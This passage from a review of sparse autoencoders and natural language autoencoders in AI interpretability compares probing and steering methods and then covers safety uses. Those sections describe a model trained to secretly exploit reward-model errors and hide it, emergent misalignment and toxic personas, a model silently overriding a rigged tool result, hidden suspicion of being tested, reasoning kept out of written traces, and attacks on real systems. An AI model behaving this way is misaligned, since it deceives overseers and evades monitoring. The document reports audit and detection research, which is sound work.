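The residual stream has no neurons of its own, and its coordinates have no special meaning, so the Goodfire results don't make the stream readable directly. They do offer another way to break it down. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed output vector to the stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. If $n_{kj}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in layer $k$ and $o_{kj}$ is its output vector, then, leaving out any constant bias,

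$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} a_k + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \sum_j n_{kj}\, o_{kj}.$$

This is exact, with no error term, but it leaves the attention outputs $a_k$ unexplained, and the list of neurons is very long. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the list has about 100 neurons per dimension of the stream. If only the strongest 7.8% mattered, as in Tigges and colleagues' experiment, about eight per dimension would remain. By comparison, an autoencoder with 64 active features in a 768-dimensional stream uses one feature for every 12 dimensions.

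Neurons compare better with autoencoder features when the aim is to trace how a model does one particular task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that descriptions based on MLP neurons are as sparse as those based on sparse autoencoders. They read each neuron's activation before the layer projects the activations down to the width of the stream. After that projection, the numbers are coordinates of the stream and no longer belong to individual neurons.

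Readable neurons also wouldn't show that the stream is free of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that polysemantic neurons and superposition are separate claims. Readable neurons may even go with more superposition in the stream. If most neurons have distinct jobs, the stream has to hold far more output vectors than it has dimensions, so many of them must overlap. The stream would be less crowded if many neurons wrote versions of the same few concepts, but neither Goodfire's loss figures nor its description scores measure whether they do.

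Neurons could, however, help to check whether a feature represents one of the model's own variables. If it does, the neurons that write along its decoder direction should have related functions, and changing the feature should affect later neurons whose functions involve the same concept. There would be no reason to expect both patterns from a feature that only reflects how the autoencoder divided up the activation.

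## Does the encoder-decoder pair beat simpler ways of reading and changing a model?

A feature can be useful even if it isn't one of the model's own variables. Researchers test this by giving sparse autoencoders a practical task and comparing them with simpler methods. Four rivals come up most often:

- A linear probe is a classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect one concept from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates.
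- A difference-of-means vector is the average activation on texts that express a concept minus the average on texts that don't, and adding it to the residual stream steers the model towards the concept.
- Prompting means asking the model in words to express a concept, or asking a model whether a text contains it.
- Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the behaviour we want, either by changing all its weights or by training a small addition to them, as in the popular method LoRA.

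### Detecting known concepts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and took the activation at the last token. They trained five kinds of ordinary classifier, including logistic regression and small neural networks, directly on these activations. To compare, they encoded the activations with a sparse autoencoder, kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on those features.

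The encoder can't add information to the activation, but it could still help when labels are scarce. With 20 labelled examples and 3,584 coordinates, infinitely many probes fit the examples perfectly, and many of them will fail on new text. If a single feature already represents the concept, a classifier restricted to a few features is less likely to fit the examples but fail on new text.

To test this fairly, Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much the average test score rose when they added autoencoders to a set of other methods. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on held-out validation examples and applied it to the test examples. Choosing the method before testing prevents researchers from trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever one happened to do best on the test.

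With up to 1,024 balanced examples, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. The team then cut the training set to as few as two examples and varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%. Autoencoder probes gave no average improvement at any setting, although the procedure chose them on up to 40 datasets. They also didn't help when the team mislabeled up to half of the training examples. The validation labels were wrong too in that test, so the team compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression.

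Autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, such as by being in another language. The feature labels helped explain some of these failures. For example, the eight features selected for detecting the phrase "living room" included one for living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature that a language model judged most relevant raised the AUROC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another.

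The team also tried using features to find misleading correlations and faulty labels in the datasets. This looked promising at first, but simple methods without an autoencoder gave similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the same researchers, describes the final results as substantially more negative than those they published earlier.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar conclusion on a task closer to practical safety work: detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which worked very well and needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Other applications had also failed, including attempts to make a model forget specific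 knowledge, and problems such as absorption had become apparent.

The team still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. But in December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI.

### Steering towards known concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope features, so each concept had a feature that was supposed to match it. A language model wrote the example texts, and the methods that needed training used 144 labelled examples per concept. The detection test included texts that used a related word in a different sense.

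Wu and colleagues tested how well each steering method could bring the concept into the models' answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it expressed the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each method, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and measured its score on the other half.

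| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

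ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, uses labelled examples to learn a single direction that has to work for both detection and steering.

Poor labels explain most of the autoencoder's low detection score. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the feature that best separated the training examples, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They say the automatic labels often describe individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas. However, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so this test could hardly show whether using the model's activations helps.

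Choosing a better detector didn't improve steering, which fits the earlier evidence that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its effect. The steering scores are also worse than they look, because an answer scores between 1 and 2 if it gets at least 1 on all three ratings, and zero otherwise. So an average of 0.165 means that at most 16.5% of the answers avoided a zero rating, compared with at least 45% for prompting.

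The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the autoencoder. A probe's direction, like an encoder's, can include parts that only cancel out interference from other concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen call their work a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. When they used labelled data to select and relabel features, steering came close to the benchmark's LoRA results. The dictionaries therefore contained much better steering directions than the original labels suggested. But finding them took labelled data, so sparse autoencoders lose one of their main advantages over supervised methods. Prompting also scored about 45% higher than LoRA in *AxBench*, so even matching LoRA would leave steering well behind prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also found evidence that steering may not require very sparse autoencoders.

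### Does better reconstruction make features more useful?

Most new autoencoder designs aim to reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active features. *SAEBench* (2025) tested whether better reconstruction also makes autoencoders more useful. It measured how well single features detect concepts, how often absorption occurs, whether editing features can remove a misleading association or a piece of knowledge, and how accurately a language model can describe the features. Better reconstruction didn't reliably lead to better results on these tests. Matryoshka autoencoders, for example, reconstructed activations slightly less well than other designs but were better at separating concepts.

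Widening the dictionary made little difference to Kantamneni and colleagues' probes, even though it improves reconstruction. The probes did better when the autoencoder had more active features and when the classifier could use more of the features. Both changes move away from the small number of readable features that the sparsity penalty is meant to produce. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks researchers care about.

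### Finding concepts nobody thought to look for

In all of these comparisons, the researchers knew which concept they wanted. Peng and several co-authors argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are the wrong tool for known concepts and that their real advantage is in discovering unknown ones. An autoencoder learns its whole dictionary without labels, so it can find concepts that nobody would have thought to train a probe to detect. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the supervised methods in *AxBench* require concepts to be known in advance.

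#### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic created a good test of this argument in March 2025. According to Jermyn, a researcher at the company, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden misaligned objective and asked teams who didn't know the objective to investigate.

The model's objective was to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. It first learned from documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams discovered the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth team had no access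 to the model's weights or training data.

Since the successful teams had several tools, their success doesn't show how much the autoencoder contributed. Later experiments used AI agents as auditors and tested the tools separately. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) cites a finding from these experiments that agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. The paper raises the concern that the autoencoder was essentially a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating passages.

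In one set of tests, agents were given an autoencoder trained on general text, along with various other tools. Adding the autoencoder didn't reliably increase their success, whichever other tools they had. The agents found features for individual preferences, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but no feature for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. An autoencoder can therefore learn without labels and still miss an unknown concept, because the concept has to be common enough in its training data to get a feature.

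#### Personas and emergent misalignment

Sparse autoencoders have done better in a second case, the study of emergent misalignment. This is when fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving incorrect financial advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside such models.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe the approach as comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning. It first picks out the features whose activations changed most, then tests which of them affect the model's behaviour. The most important features appeared to represent personas, including a toxic one. Steering with these features could make a normal model misbehave or make a fine-tuned one misbehave less.

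A difference-of-means vector between the two models would also give a steering direction, but it would combine everything that fine-tuning had changed and wouldn't show that a persona was involved. The dictionary divides this change into parts that researchers can examine and test separately. Nobody had to suspect a persona in advance, so this is a fairly good example of the kind of discovery Peng et al. had in mind.

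Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used such features to prevent the problem. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a misaligned version of it on 44 prompts and selected a small number of features that could both cause and reduce misalignment. They then fine-tuned the original model on bad advice and added a penalty:

$$L_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \in K^+} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_k^{\text{new}} - f_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_k^{\text{base}} - f_k^{\text{new}}\big)^2\right]$$

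$K^+$ contains the features that rise in the misaligned model, and $K^-$ contains those that fall. $f_k^{\text{new}}$ is the activation of feature $k$ in the model being fine-tuned, and $f_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in an unchanged copy. If a feature in $K^+$ has an activation of 2 in the copy, an activation of 3 in the model being fine-tuned adds a penalty of 1, while an activation of 1 adds nothing. The penalty therefore applies only when training pushes these features in the harmful direction.

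Across six kinds of training data, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93%. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4%. The features came from the experiment on financial advice but also worked for the other subjects. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report a better balance between safety and performance than with several other methods, including keeping the model's overall predictions close to the original ones, changing the training prompts and steering during training.

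This is one of the clearest cases of features beating simpler methods. But the protection weakened with longer fine-tuning, and misalignment could return. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that other features or layers had started to play the same role. They also needed an already misaligned model to find the features, so the method can't protect against a kind of misalignment that nobody has yet produced.

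#### Audits of new models in 2026

Anthropic used features alongside other tools in its 2026 audits of new Claude models. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict.

A newer tool, which describes activations in words, suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the calculator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how features influence each other and the output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced its final answer more than the calculator's result did. The features confirmed and added detail to an explanation that the newer tool had already suggested.

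The audit used simpler methods for some purposes. To make Opus 4.6 more or less likely to treat its situation as a test, the auditors steered it with the difference between its activations on a prompt announcing a test and its activations on a matched prompt without the announcement.

### An autoencoder whose code is text

The tool that described the activations in words is a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. The researcher Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method at about the same time. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA has an encoder and a decoder that reconstruct a residual-stream activation, but the code between them is a few paragraphs of ordinary text instead of a list of feature activations.

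The encoder, called the activation verbaliser, is a copy of the language model under study. Its prompt asks for a description of an activation and contains a placeholder token. The researchers replace that token's embedding with the activation, and the verbaliser writes a description one token at a time. The decoder, called the activation reconstructor, is another copy of the model, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description. A linear map then turns this copy's activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

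If $h$ is the original activation, $z$ is the description and $R$ is the reconstructor, training tries to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor can learn from this error directly, but no gradient passes back to the verbaliser through the separate words it outputs, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the verbaliser with reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to a better reconstruction more likely.

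The reconstruction error doesn't require the text to be readable, since any code that the reconstructor can decode would lower it. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this by first training both halves on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, and by penalising the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting behaviour. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

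After the first stage of training, NLAs typically explain 30% to 40% of the variance in activations, and finished NLAs explain 60% to 80%. Many sparse autoencoders score in roughly the same range, but we can't compare the scores directly because the models, layers and scaling differ. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA leaves an error term, which may be large.

#### Editing the description

Researchers can change the model by editing the text. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the NLA suggested that it was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the words connected with rabbits in the description with ones connected with mice, reconstructed both versions, and took the difference $\Delta$. They then changed the activation to

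$$h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. As with an ordinary feature edit, adding only the difference leaves the error term in place. The model usually stopped writing "rabbit", but the edit worked properly only about half the time and sometimes produced odd sentences. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, which removes the error, didn't change the rhyme at all.

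#### Results in audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents different sets of tools to investigate the model with the hidden objective. An agent succeeded if it found that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models. Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing any of the training data, and an NLA also helped agents that could search all of it. According to Noqta, a website that reported on the work, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for the alternatives.

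The comparison with sparse autoencoders isn't entirely fair, because the NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation and its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as a strength, because training brings out knowledge already in the model. But when a description names the study, that information could come from the verbaliser's weights as well as from the activation.

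The result also depended on the layer and on which training data the agents could search. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model produced text that mentioned specific preferences but not reward models. When agents could search only the early training data, they usually found the invented documents there quickly, and the NLA added nothing.

The NLA was of more practical use in the audit of Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned that language long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a foreign speaker. The team therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left untranslated, and later found such examples.

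NLAs can also show that a model suspects it is being tested when it doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of 50 random tokens from each answer and looked for references to being evaluated. On 10 of 16 tests, they found such references in more than 5% of answers, and on seven of those tests the model never mentioned the suspicion in its written reasoning. Two of 50 real coding sessions gave a positive result, and both were about designing tests. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. The numbers don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested, and on a test about blackmail the method missed suspicion that the model had expressed openly.

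#### When the description is wrong

The main risk is that the text includes things the activation doesn't contain. Text from NLAs often contains false claims about what the model has read. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the text included a specific source that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme are more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that claims are more reliable when they appear in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Deleting a true claim also harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

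They tested these patterns on claims about the input, which anyone can check against the original text, but we have no comparable way to check claims about what the model is thinking. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post about testing the method, avoids calling implausible descriptions false because they might reflect something the model is really computing.

A verbaliser is a full language model, so it can output conclusions that the model under study never computed. A sparse autoencoder is less prone to this error because its encoder is a single simple step, but a feature's label can still be wrong. However, a verbaliser can describe combinations of ideas that have no feature of their own, and it may be able to read information that isn't stored along fixed directions.

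NLAs also take a lot of compute. Training one for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, not counting the first stage. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing the activation at every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how models work by breaking them down into interpretable components. That goal has proved difficult to reach, and the team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

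Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to supervise it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly. Models have also taken unwanted actions, including attacks on real computer systems, and investigators need to know what led to them.

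The team is also working on linear ways to read activations. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved Jacobian lens, which uses gradients to build one matrix per layer that translates activations into concepts the model is representing. The lens, linear probes and sparse autoencoders all take far less compute to run than a verbaliser, so any of them could be applied to every token in cases where an NLA could read only a sample.
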